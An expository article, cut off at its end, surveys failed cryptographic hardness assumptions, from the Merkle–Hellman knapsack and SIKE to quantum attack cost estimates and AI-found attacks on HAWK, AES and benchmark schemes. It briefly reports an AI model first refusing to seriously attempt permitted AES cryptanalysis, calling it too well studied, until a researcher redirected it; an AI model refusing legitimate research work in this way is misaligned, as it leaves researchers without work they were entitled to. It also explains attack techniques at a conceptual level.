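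The NP-hard range is much smaller for the shortest vector problem (SVP). Ajtai proved in 1998 that the exact problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions, and Wan (2026), in *NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean space*, removed the randomness. *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026) extends this to every constant factor. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓp Norm with p > 2*, adapted OpenAI's encoding to prove hardness for approximation factors up to a small power of the dimension. They credit the main results to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which followed a general strategy they had suggested. Their theorem does not cover ordinary Euclidean length, which corresponds to p = 2.

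Most lattice schemes in practical use save space by using lattices with extra algebraic structure. *NP-hardness of ideal lattice problems* (2026) extends the hardness results to some structured lattices, with approximation factors of √2 for shortest vectors and n^(1/2-ε) for closest vectors. The proof applies to totally real number systems, which do not include the cyclotomic ones behind most deployed lattice schemes.

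Even where a worst-case theorem applies, it may guarantee little at the sizes people use. Peikert pointed out that reductions from the worst case to the average case usually increase the dimension, and gave a tenfold increase as an illustration. With such a reduction, the theorem would guarantee only that a scheme in dimension 1,000 is at least as hard to break as worst-case lattice problems in dimension 100. An algorithm that solves the exact shortest vector problem in dimension n in about 2^(0.7n) steps, roughly what three preprints achieved in August 2026, needs only about 2^70 steps in dimension 100. The scheme may be much harder to break than that, but the theorem does not prove it. Designers therefore set the dimension by estimating how much computation the best known attacks on random instances would need, and the security of the chosen key length depends on nobody finding a much better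 attack.

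## How have hardness assumptions failed?

Researchers have found much better attacks several times since public-key cryptography began in 1976, and the assumptions failed in different ways. Some schemes relied on an easy special case of a hard problem. Other problems stayed hard but took less computation to solve than designers had expected. An attacker with a quantum computer would fall outside the usual definition of an efficient adversary. Some security proofs also replace a real hash function with an ideal one that no program can match.

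### The Merkle–Hellman knapsack

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes in 1978. It uses the subset sum problem, a form of the knapsack problem in which the task is to find which whole numbers on a list add up to a given target. Subset sum is NP-complete, but it is easy when every number on the list is larger than the sum of the numbers before it.

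Suppose Alice's private list is 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, 57, 120, 251, which has this property. Anyone who knows the list can split a total into its parts by starting with the largest number and working down. To disguise the list, Alice multiplies each number by 41 and takes the remainder after division by 491, a modulus larger than the sum of the list. For example, 251 × 41 = 10,291, which leaves 471. She publishes the resulting list 82, 123, 287, 83, 248, 373, 10, 471 and keeps everything else secret.

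Bob encrypts the bits 01101011 by adding the public numbers in the positions where the message has a 1. He sends 123 + 287 + 248 + 10 + 471 = 1,139. Alice multiplies this by 12 to undo the multiplication by 41, since 12 × 41 = 492, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 491. She gets 13,668, which leaves a remainder of 411. She then works down her private list and finds that 411 = 251 + 120 + 30 + 7 + 3. These numbers are in positions 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2, which are the positions of the 1s in Bob's message.

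Eve could read the message if she had a fast algorithm for subset sum, so breaking the scheme is no harder than subset sum. Proving the scheme secure would require a reduction in the other direction, from arbitrary subset sum problems to the ones that Alice's procedure generates, and nobody had one. Eve needs to solve only problems whose lists have a hidden easy structure, and the NP-completeness of subset sum is not evidence that those are hard.

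Adi Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack in 1982. Eve does not need Alice's own multiplier and modulus, because any pair that turns the public list back into an easy one will do. Her search relies on some of Alice's private numbers being very small. Dividing 12 × 82 by 491 leaves a remainder of only 2, so the fraction 12/491 lies just above a multiple of 1/82. For the same reason, it lies just above multiples of 1/123 and 1/287. Eve therefore looks for places where multiples of all three fractions coincide. One is 1/41, so she tries fractions slightly larger than that.

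The fraction 13/532 works. Multiplying the public list by 13 and reducing modulo 532 gives 2, 3, 7, 15, 32, 61, 130, 271, another easy list with a sum below the modulus. Multiplying Bob's 1,139 by 13 gives 14,807, which reduces to 443 = 271 + 130 + 32 + 7 + 3. These five numbers are in the same positions as before, so Eve has read the message without finding Alice's key.

With numbers this small, the multiples coincide exactly. In a key of realistic size they only come very close together, and Shamir used Hendrik Lenstra's integer programming algorithm to find where they do. That algorithm is fast when there are few unknowns, and there are few here because the attack needs only a handful of the public numbers.

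The assumption had stood for four years, and the scheme was not widely used. Merkle had offered $100 for breaking the basic scheme and $1,000 for breaking a version that repeats the disguise several times. Ernest Brickell broke the repeated version in 1984.

### SIKE and the extra points

SIKE, a more recent scheme, failed in a similar way after far more scrutiny. It was a candidate in the competition that the US standards institute NIST runs to choose post-quantum schemes. It was built on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011.

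An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves this addition. The curves that SIDH uses form a huge network linked by simple isogenies. The general isogeny problem is to find a route between two given curves.

In SIDH, Alice and Bob start at the same public curve, and each takes a secret walk and publishes the curve where it ends. To reach a shared secret, each then repeats their own walk from the curve the other published. Alice's directions refer to points on the starting curve, so she can follow them from Bob's curve only if he tells her where his walk sends two of those points. Bob therefore publishes these two images, and Alice does the same for him. Attackers also see the images, which makes their problem easier than the general one, though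 for a decade nobody could show that it was easy.

On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that uses the extra points. The attacker guesses the next few steps of Bob's secret walk. She uses the published points to combine two curves into a surface and follow a map from it to another surface. A theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 implies that the second surface splits into two curves if the guess is right. A wrong guess almost never produces such a split, so the attacker can check each stretch of the walk separately instead of having to guess the whole walk at once.

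Before *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), the best known general attack took about the fourth root of p operations, where p is the prime that sets the size of the scheme. That is about 2^108 operations for SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST. The final version of the paper reports that the new attack breaks SIKEp434 in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The first version took about an hour, and less than a day for the largest parameters, which were meant to reach NIST's highest security level. Two days after the attack appeared, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland planned to demonstrate it in a talk, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), on a smaller instance for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. The program needed less than five minutes to break that instance.

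SIDH had gone unbroken for eleven years. Craig Costello of Microsoft marked its tenth anniversary in 2021 with the paper *The case for SIKE*, and NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022, 25 days before the attack. SIKE was not yet a standard, but Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic in 2019, alongside ordinary elliptic-curve encryption. Two earlier partial attacks, listed in the slides for Castryck and Decru's 2023 talk *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, had given some warning. One worked against versions with unbalanced parameters and the other against users who reuse a key. Both exploited the extra points, but neither applied to SIKE as submitted.

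The general isogeny problem, finding a route between two curves, remained unbroken. A few days after the break, Onuki (小貫, 2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, distinguished it from the easier version with auxiliary points. Isogeny schemes that publish no such points, such as the key exchange CSIDH, were unaffected. This did not help SIKE's users, because their security had depended on the easier version.

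### Attacks that cost less than expected

Factoring has become easier much more gradually. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with RSA under a 129-digit modulus, and Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring the modulus would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994 with eight months of spare computer time. Most of the difference came from better algorithms.

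The number field sieve, the fastest known classical algorithm for factoring large numbers, followed in the early 1990s. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the key length but faster than any polynomial, so larger keys are still much harder to break. A team used it to factor a 512-bit number in 1999, when many websites still used keys of that size, and another team finished a 768-bit number in 2009 after about 2,000 core-years (years of work by one processor core). Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 795-bit number in 2019 in only about 900 core-years, which they said was significantly less computation than earlier records had led people to expect. In 2020 they factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, in about 2,700 core-years.

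These records show which keys are too short, but they do not contradict the hardness assumption for factoring, which is not about any particular key length. Extrapolating from RSA-250 with the sieve's asymptotic formula suggests that a 2,048-bit modulus needs about 200 billion times as much work to factor. Today's common key length therefore has a large margin, as long as nobody finds a better algorithm than the sieve.

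Users had decades of notice that short keys were unsafe, but some kept them. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 scan which found that 8.4 per cent of the top million web domains still accepted discrete logarithm groups of only 512 bits, a legacy of old US export rules. Two groups accounted for 92 per cent of these servers. Sharing groups greatly reduced the computation needed per victim, because most of it depends only on the group. After a week of computation for one group, the researchers who ran the scan could find any logarithm in it in about a minute.

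The hash function SHA-1 did not last as long. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 160 bits long for SHA-1. There are more files than fingerprints, so some pairs of files must share one. The assumption is that nobody can find such a pair, called a collision, in fewer than about 2^80 steps, which is roughly how many it takes to hash random files until two fingerprints match. A signature on the fingerprint of one file in the pair is also valid for the other.

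NIST published the hash function SHA-1 in 1995. Ten years later, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that would take about 2^69 steps, more than they could carry out. In February 2017, Marc Stevens and colleagues at Google and the research institute CWI in Amsterdam produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. This took about 2^63 evaluations of the function, equivalent to about 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 100 years on a single graphics card. They calculated that the more expensive of the attack's two phases would have cost about $110,000 at the lowest cloud prices.

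SHA-1 was used almost everywhere, including in the certificates that identify websites, but its users had unusually good warning. People had known for twelve years that the function was weaker than intended. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel projected that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, which turned out to be a fair forecast. The major browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates at about the time the collision appeared. Finding a second file that matches a given fingerprint is a different problem, and it is still infeasible for SHA-1.

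### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor integers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. RSA was then 17 years old, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on the hardness of discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, was nine. The usual definition of an efficient adversary excludes quantum computers, so Shor's result leaves open whether factoring is hard for ordinary computers. But users care about any machine an attacker can build, whether or not the definition covers it.

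The algorithm finds factors by finding a period. Pappalardo and colleagues illustrate this with N = 77 and the number 18. The powers of 18, reduced modulo 77, begin 18, 16, 57 and repeat after the 30th, which is 1. So 77 divides 18^30 - 1, which equals (18^15 - 1)(18^15 + 1). Since 18^15 leaves a remainder of 43, the two factors leave 42 and 44. Neither is divisible by 77, so each shares a prime factor with it. The greatest common divisor of 42 and 77 is 7, and that of 44 and 77 is 11. If the period is odd, or if 77 divides the second factor, the algorithm starts again with another number, and at least half of all choices work.

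An ordinary computer can do everything here quickly except find the period, which is extremely long for a real key. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of a huge range of exponents and computes the corresponding powers in a single pass. Measuring the result at this point would give only one random power, so the algorithm first applies a Fourier transform, which makes most outcomes cancel and leaves those close to a whole multiple of 1/r, where r is the period. A few such measurements are enough to work out r.

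### What a quantum attack would cost

The practical threat from Shor's algorithm depends on how large a quantum computer it needs. Physical qubits have high error rates, so designers combine many of them into one logical qubit that fails very rarely. Resource estimates count both qubits and Toffoli gates, the logical operations that usually account for most of the running time.

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA modulus in eight hours. Gidney lowered the estimate in 2025 to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, as Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. In February 2026 *The Pinnacle Architecture* lowered it to fewer than 100,000 qubits by assuming error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits. Cain,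 Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, considered single atoms held by lasers, which can be moved next to each other but operate slowly.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography would take 18 to 23 minutes on fewer than half a million superconducting qubits. Their white paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, was led by Google and used secp256k1, the curve that protects Bitcoin, as its example. In September, Thomas Häner and colleagues estimated that the same task would take 26 days on 20,000 trapped ions. In October, Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob, published estimates for both RSA and elliptic curves. They assume "cat qubits", superconducting devices that suppress one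 of the two main types of error by design.

| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney (2025) | under 1 million | under a week | |
| RSA-2048 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | under 100,000 | about a month | one week with 139,000 |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues | about 102,000 | 97 days | |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.25 hours with about 611,000 |
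| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | **circuits unpublished** |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | about 26,000 | about 10 days or less | **times apparently rely on the same unpublished circuits** |
| 256-bit curve | Häner and colleagues | 20,000 | 26 days | |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 | 62 minutes | rough upper bound |

These figures are hard to compare because they are based on different assumptions about hardware. The cat-qubit estimate for RSA assumes that each qubit suffers an error of the type that cat qubits suppress about once in a century. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the longest average time between such errors that Alice & Bob has reported is 44 minutes. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a full machine that achieved about an hour would need 45,000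 qubits.

No existing machine comes close to running any of these attacks. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest current processors at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the best demonstrations at no more than about a hundred logical qubits. The attacks on elliptic curves need well over a thousand logical qubits and tens of millions of Toffoli gates. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not computed with them.

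A long computation is also fragile, since one uncorrected error can ruin it. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, therefore asked how far an attacker could break it into shorter runs. Their baseline is the design of Häner and colleagues, which uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates per run. They prove that, for a broad class of methods, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 if the total work can grow no more than tenfold. Their own design also uses more efficient arithmetic, and needs 102 runs, each 3.87 times smaller than a baseline run. An attacker could therefore use a less reliable machine, but would have to do nearly nine times as much total work.

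Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits because, they said, a detailed blueprint could help criminals. They instead published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. It shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly performs point addition, the step that takes up most of the attack's computation, on 9,000 test inputs. A circuit that failed on 1 per cent of inputs would pass 9,000 random tests with a probability of about 5 in 10^40. A hash function computes the test inputs from the circuit, so Google did not choose them freely. The argument therefore holds only if the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers.

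The secrecy soon mattered less, because equivalent circuits were published within three months. In June André Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar numbers of qubits and gates in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to improve such a circuit. The score was the number of logical qubits times the number of Toffoli gates, and by 26 July the best entry had reached about 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. The contest task was somewhat easier than the one an attacker faces, but a version adapted to the full attack also used fewer qubits and fewer gates than Google's. Google's estimate for the logical circuit is therefore credible even to someone who doesn't trust its proof.

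RSA and elliptic curves protect much of the world's communication, so this failure affects far more users than the end of SIKE did. Cryptographers have had more than thirty years of warning, but anyone who records encrypted traffic now can read it once a capable quantum computer exists. It is harder to judge how much time is left. According to a comparison by Pappalardo and colleagues, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048, multiplied by the running time, has fallen by a factor of 100,000 in fifteen years. They propose computing a 512-bit discrete logarithm as a milestone, which would take 21 minutes with 6,656 cat qubits. They also warn that people trust post-quantum schemes because no quantum attacks on them are known, and that researchers should study attacks on these schemes as hard as they have studied Shor's algorithm.

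### Proofs with an ideal hash function

Security proofs commonly depend on a well-behaved hash function, as Google's does. Many practical schemes have proofs only in the random oracle model, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed as a design method in 1993. In this model the hash function is truly random. Everyone can ask for its value on any input, but nobody has a formula for it. Designers prove a scheme secure in the model and then replace the random function with a real one such as SHA-3. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020) calls this replacement only a heuristic, but notes that standards have long included schemes that depend on it, such as the encryption method RSA-OAEP.

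In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version adds one rule to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a computer program, with the message's own text as input, and reveals the private key if the output equals the hash of the message.

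This rule does almost no harm with a random hash function. A program written in advance can only guess the value, so an attacker who tries a million messages against a 256-bit hash succeeds with probability about 2^-236. With a real hash function, the attacker can submit the function's own code as the message. Running that code on its own text produces the hash of the message, so the signer reveals the key. The proof is correct, and the hash function may have no weakness. The attack works because a real hash function, unlike a random one, can be written as a short program.

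No sensible designer would add such a rule, and the counterexample did not break any scheme in use. For 27 years, cryptographers could answer that all the known failures were contrived.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) instead attacks a standard protocol, based on the GKR protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008. GKR lets a verifier check the output of a long computation without repeating it. The attacked protocol also uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, which dates from 1986 and turns an interactive proof into a single message by letting the prover compute each of the verifier's random questions as a hash of everything sent so far. If the hash function were random, the prover could not predict the questions before committing to its claims.

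A small example shows the central trick. Suppose the prover claims that a program outputs two zeros, but it actually outputs y0 and y1. The verifier picks a random integer r from 0 to 100 and, using later rounds of the protocol, checks that y0(1 - r) + y1·r is divisible by 101. If the outputs are not both zero, at most one value of r passes this test, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 in 101. Real systems use a far larger number than 101.

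With the Fiat–Shamir transform, r is the hash of data that the program can also read. A cheating prover can therefore choose a program that computes r and outputs r and r - 1. The test gives r(1 - r) + (r - 1)r, which is 0 for every r, so the verifier always accepts. But at least one of the outputs is not zero, so the claim is false. The published attack has to do this inside a full proof system, but it works for any hash function. The paper also shows how to turn any program into another with identical behaviour for which a prover can "prove" any output. A guarantee for such a system therefore has to depend on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

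Developers already used proof systems of this kind, particularly for blockchains, where a short proof can replace re-executing many transactions. Experts disagree about how much the attack matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says the situations the attack covers are still highly contrived, and he expects no practical break to follow. The cryptographer Matthew Green is more worried about the method behind the proofs, and warns in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world. The danger is greatest where an attacker can supply the program being verified, as in a public system that accepts programs from strangers, and much lower for a bank that checks proofs about one fixed program of its own.

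## Do the assumptions hold up against AI cryptanalysis?

Nobody can test a hardness assumption against every efficient adversary. The evidence for an assumption is that skilled people have looked for attacks and failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on how many people looked, how long they spent and what tools they had. Few people do this work, and many schemes have had only brief attention. In 2026 AI models began to find attacks that the experts had missed.

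In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) distinguishes this work from older research that trained neural networks on encrypted data. The newer systems are large language models that analyze the scheme itself. They read its specification and the research literature, look for a mathematical weakness and write programs to test it.

### The problem behind HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme from 2022. Its signatures take just 555 bytes, signing is fast, and it uses only whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme to reach the third round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes.

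Its security depends on a lattice isomorphism problem. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (5, 2) and (2, 1) form a basis of the ordinary grid of whole-number points. Suppose Alice keeps these vectors secret and publishes only their squared lengths, 29 and 5, and their inner product, 5·2 + 2·1 = 12. Everyone knows that these numbers describe the grid, but not how its axes lie relative to Alice's vectors.

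Eve can compute the length of any combination from the published numbers. Taking the first vector a times and the second b times gives a squared length of 29a² + 24ab + 5b². If she finds combinations of length 1, she has found the axes. One is a = 1, b = -2, which gives 29 - 48 + 20 = 1, and another is a = -2, b = 5, which gives 116 - 240 + 125 = 1. When she writes Alice's vectors in terms of these axes, she gets back (5, 2) and (2, 1), or a rotated or mirrored copy that works just as well. Eve can therefore recover the key by finding shortest vectors.

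This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, hides a grid of 1,024 dimensions. Its designers gave the keys algebraic structure to keep them small. The secret key is a 2 × 2 matrix B whose entries are polynomials with 512 coefficients each.

The designers had already repaired one of HAWK's assumptions. Their argument against forgery used a game in which the adversary receives many short vectors and must produce one more. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a way to win by using a symmetry, a map that moves the grid onto itself without changing any length, to turn a short vector into a new one. The designers then changed the rules to exclude vectors obtained this way.

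The following year, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a further symmetry could reduce key recovery to a problem of at most half the dimension, which would halve the number of security bits. They knew of no such symmetry and wrote that HAWK's security was unaffected. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, so the team knew what kind of discovery would weaken the scheme.

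### How the attack works

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack that finds this symmetry. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, start from an operation τ that flips the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient in a polynomial. For HAWK-512, where n = 512, the attack has three steps:

1. Applying τ to the secret matrix B gives another matrix, τ(B). The attacker knows neither, but the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which describes how they differ, satisfies linear equations that she can write down from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice with 512 dimensions instead of 1,024, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
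2. This lattice has the same shape for every key. It is a grid with 257 perpendicular directions of one length and 255 that are √2 times as long. For a lattice of this shape, an adapted version of a method by Léo Ducas finds all 514 shortest vectors by solving shortest vector problems in dimension 257 at most.
3. Flipping signs does not change whether a number is odd or even, so V differs from the identity matrix only by even numbers. Among the 514 candidates, only V and -V pass this test. V provides the missing symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles turns it into a key that can sign anything Alice could sign.

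The best earlier attack on HAWK-512 had to solve shortest vector problems in dimension 452. The table compares the attacks by the number of elementary logic gates they need under the designers' cost model.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension, earlier attack | 452 | 940 |
| Dimension, new attack | 257 | 513 |
| Gates, earlier attack | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Gates, new attack, upper bound | 2^108 | 2^182 |
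| Gates, new attack, heuristic estimate | 2^80.8 | 2^146.5 |

Anthropic says in its blog post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the attack effectively cuts HAWK's key strength in half, which agrees with the heuristic estimates. Under the upper bounds, which multiply the work of one shortest vector computation by the largest number of computations the attack can need, the attack removes 42 of 150 bits and 106 of 288. The blog post and the paper also differ slightly on HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers published as a challenge. The blog post puts the work needed to break it at 2^64 before the attack and 2^38 after, while the paper gives 2^62 and 2^38 for a single shortest vector computation.

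Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys and recovered a working secret key for each. The attack should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). They did not attempt HAWK-512, which remains far from practical to attack.

### Sixty hours and $100,000

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 at the company's prices. Several copies of the model worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy of the model rejected the key idea too early. A second copy found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages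 until they agreed. According to the paper's disclosure, AI assistance produced most of the mathematical discoveries, while the authors mainly directed, organized and verified the work.

HAWK's designers had learned of the attack in June and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, the day after publication. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed most of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

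The textbook form of the assumption survived, since the new attack still takes exponential time, but the estimate of how large a key has to be was wrong. Like the attack on SIKE, the new attack depends on special structure and does not make the general problem easier. It does not work against Falcon, a related signature scheme, and some other number systems lack the symmetry it needs.

HAWK had passed two years of expert review, and its failure shows that two years without an attack was weaker evidence of security than it looked. In May, NIST reported that known techniques appeared not to apply to HAWK's number system, and asked for more analysis. Yet Saarinen notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients. Matthew Green makes the same point in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), and considers such attacks especially suitable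 for AI because they need thorough use of existing tools and no new mathematics.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects most of the world's encrypted data. AES scrambles a 16-byte block by repeating a round of operations, ten times for a 128-bit key. No known attack on all ten rounds is practical, so cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to measure how much security margin remains.

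Mythos improved a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds. This type of attack stores intermediate results in a huge table and looks them up instead of recomputing them. The earlier version had to guess one of 256 values and consult the table for each guess. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the guess is unnecessary. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but other optimizations more than make up for it, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast, depending on the measure used.

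The attack still needs about 2^89 cipher operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of her choice under the same key. A device that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would take more than a trillion years to do so. The improvement reduces only the number of operations the attacker performs herself, and she needs about 65,000 times as many encryptions from the victim. It is also unclear how much of the speed-up is real, because nobody can run the attack. Green calls the result a small increment in knowledge.

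The model at first refused to make a serious attempt, and described AES as too well studied to have any easy attacks left. A researcher told it in a few short messages to aim for publishable results and not to change the target. It found the central idea three days later, and produced about a billion tokens in all. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, since anyone can run the program and see whether the recovered key signs messages.

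Anthropic also reported preliminary work on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds took 2^86 work and 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Mythos developed a 13-round attack that uses fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. This is a far larger advance than the one on AES, but the full cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack covers.

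### A benchmark of 191 schemes

Individual successes do not show how often a model fails. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 191 tasks, each asking a model to break one scheme. The schemes include ciphers, hash functions, public-key encryption and signatures, and most are losing candidates from four NIST competitions. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic and the other five at universities.

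The model receives the scheme's source code and documentation and has to submit a program that wins a security game. A separate program holds the secrets and responds only to the queries that the game allows. The benchmark then reruns the attack with fresh random keys, so a false claim of success fails automatically. This check works only for attacks that are practical to run, and would not have confirmed the result on AES.

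The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Five models each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes, and Claude Mythos 5 broke the most. The known attacks are published, so a model might remember them. Fluri and colleagues therefore read the records of successful runs, and found that models often used a different attack or a variant of the known one.

The second tier holds 142 schemes with no known published practical attack. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength, and between 24 and 61 of the weakened variants. Not every success refutes a hardness assumption. The specifications of LIMA and DAGS left some details open, and the models exploited weaknesses in the code that supplied those details. An AI model also helped design many of the weakened variants, and sometimes accidentally introduced a flaw that other models then exploited.

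Two discoveries were new, as far as Fluri and colleagues know. One was an attack on SpoC, a symmetric scheme that both encrypts a message and detects tampering. Because of a flaw in the design, two models independently recovered its full 128-bit key with only two queries. The other was an attack on KINDI, a candidate for post-quantum encryption with a published proof of security against attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Mythos 5 found that an attacker can send ciphertexts to the key's owner and get information from how decryption responds, which exposed an error in the proof. The error was in the reduction and did not affect the underlying assumption, so the case shows that a proof anyone can check still needs someone to check it carefully.

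The benchmark also includes harder targets such as seven-round AES, for which it lists an older attack that uses 2^97 chosen plaintexts and 2^99 operations. The new attack takes less time but needs 256 times as much data.

### McEliece

Human researchers also made progress in 2026 on McEliece encryption, which dates from 1978 and is one of the oldest public-key schemes. Alice publishes a matrix that turns a message into a longer codeword. Bob encodes his message and flips a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. Alice can correct these errors because the code is a binary Goppa code, which she built from a secret polynomial. To anyone else the matrix should look random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct so many errors in a random code.

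A distinguisher detects that the matrix is not random, but this does not by itself decrypt anything. Classic McEliece, the modern version of the scheme, relies on a different claim, that nobody can recover a random message from its ciphertext. But if the matrix looked random, the hardness of decoding random codes would support that claim, so a good distinguisher removes one reason to believe it.

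In *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (June 2026), Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues described an attack that recovers the secret key. They conjectured that its running time grows more slowly than an exponential function of the security parameter. They tested it on challenge keys with nominal security levels of up to 248 bits, and stated that it does not break the parameters of Classic McEliece. Their first abstract included the sentence "This breaks the scheme", which they soon replaced.

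The designers replied within two weeks, in the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026), and accepted the conjectures for the sake of argument. Their main objections were these:

- For the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the attack's own cost estimates run from 2^454 to 2^610 operations. Guessing the 256-bit seed from which the key is generated takes at most 2^256 attempts, and the best known way to decrypt a single message takes about 2^150.
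- The largest demonstration took 64,000 seconds on a toy example. Software from 2008 decrypts a message of that size in 0.17 seconds on one processor core.
- The toy example corrects unusually few errors, which makes algebraic attacks much easier.
- Classic McEliece does not rely on its public keys looking random, and its designers choose key sizes from concrete attack costs, not from asymptotic formulas.

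The first objection settles the question of practical danger. The second compares two different achievements, because the new attack recovers a key that opens every message, while the older software opens one message at a time. The designers reply that, at the sizes used in practice, the new attack would be worthwhile only if someone used the same key for about 2^250 messages. The last objection is correct about what the scheme assumes, but it does not account for the trend in the attacks.

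In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues proved in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* that a distinguisher runs in time n^(O(log n)), where n is the length of the codewords. This running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. The distinguisher works on an ordinary computer and applies to every version of Classic McEliece in the NIST process. The idea came from a failed attempt to build a protocol for private database queries.

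The formula leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, and whether the attack is practical depends on that constant. For the smallest version, n is 3,488. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm binary, the formula would give about 2^138 steps, and if it were 2, about 2^277. Ghoshal and colleagues describe their concrete estimates of the computing resources required as improved but not yet practical.

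They also extend the distinguisher to an attack that decrypts messages in similar time. This attack would contradict the claim on which Classic McEliece relies much more directly, but it depends on unproven heuristics. Saarinen points out that they could not run it from start to finish on binary Goppa codes, and by mid-August he had found no convincing evidence for or against it. His own experiments with AI produced a different attack, which recovered a challenge key labelled "TII-252" in about six minutes on a laptop. The label refers to the amount of work a naive search would take, and the key belongs to the family with unusually few errors, so this result does not threaten Classic McEliece either.

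### Two claims that failed

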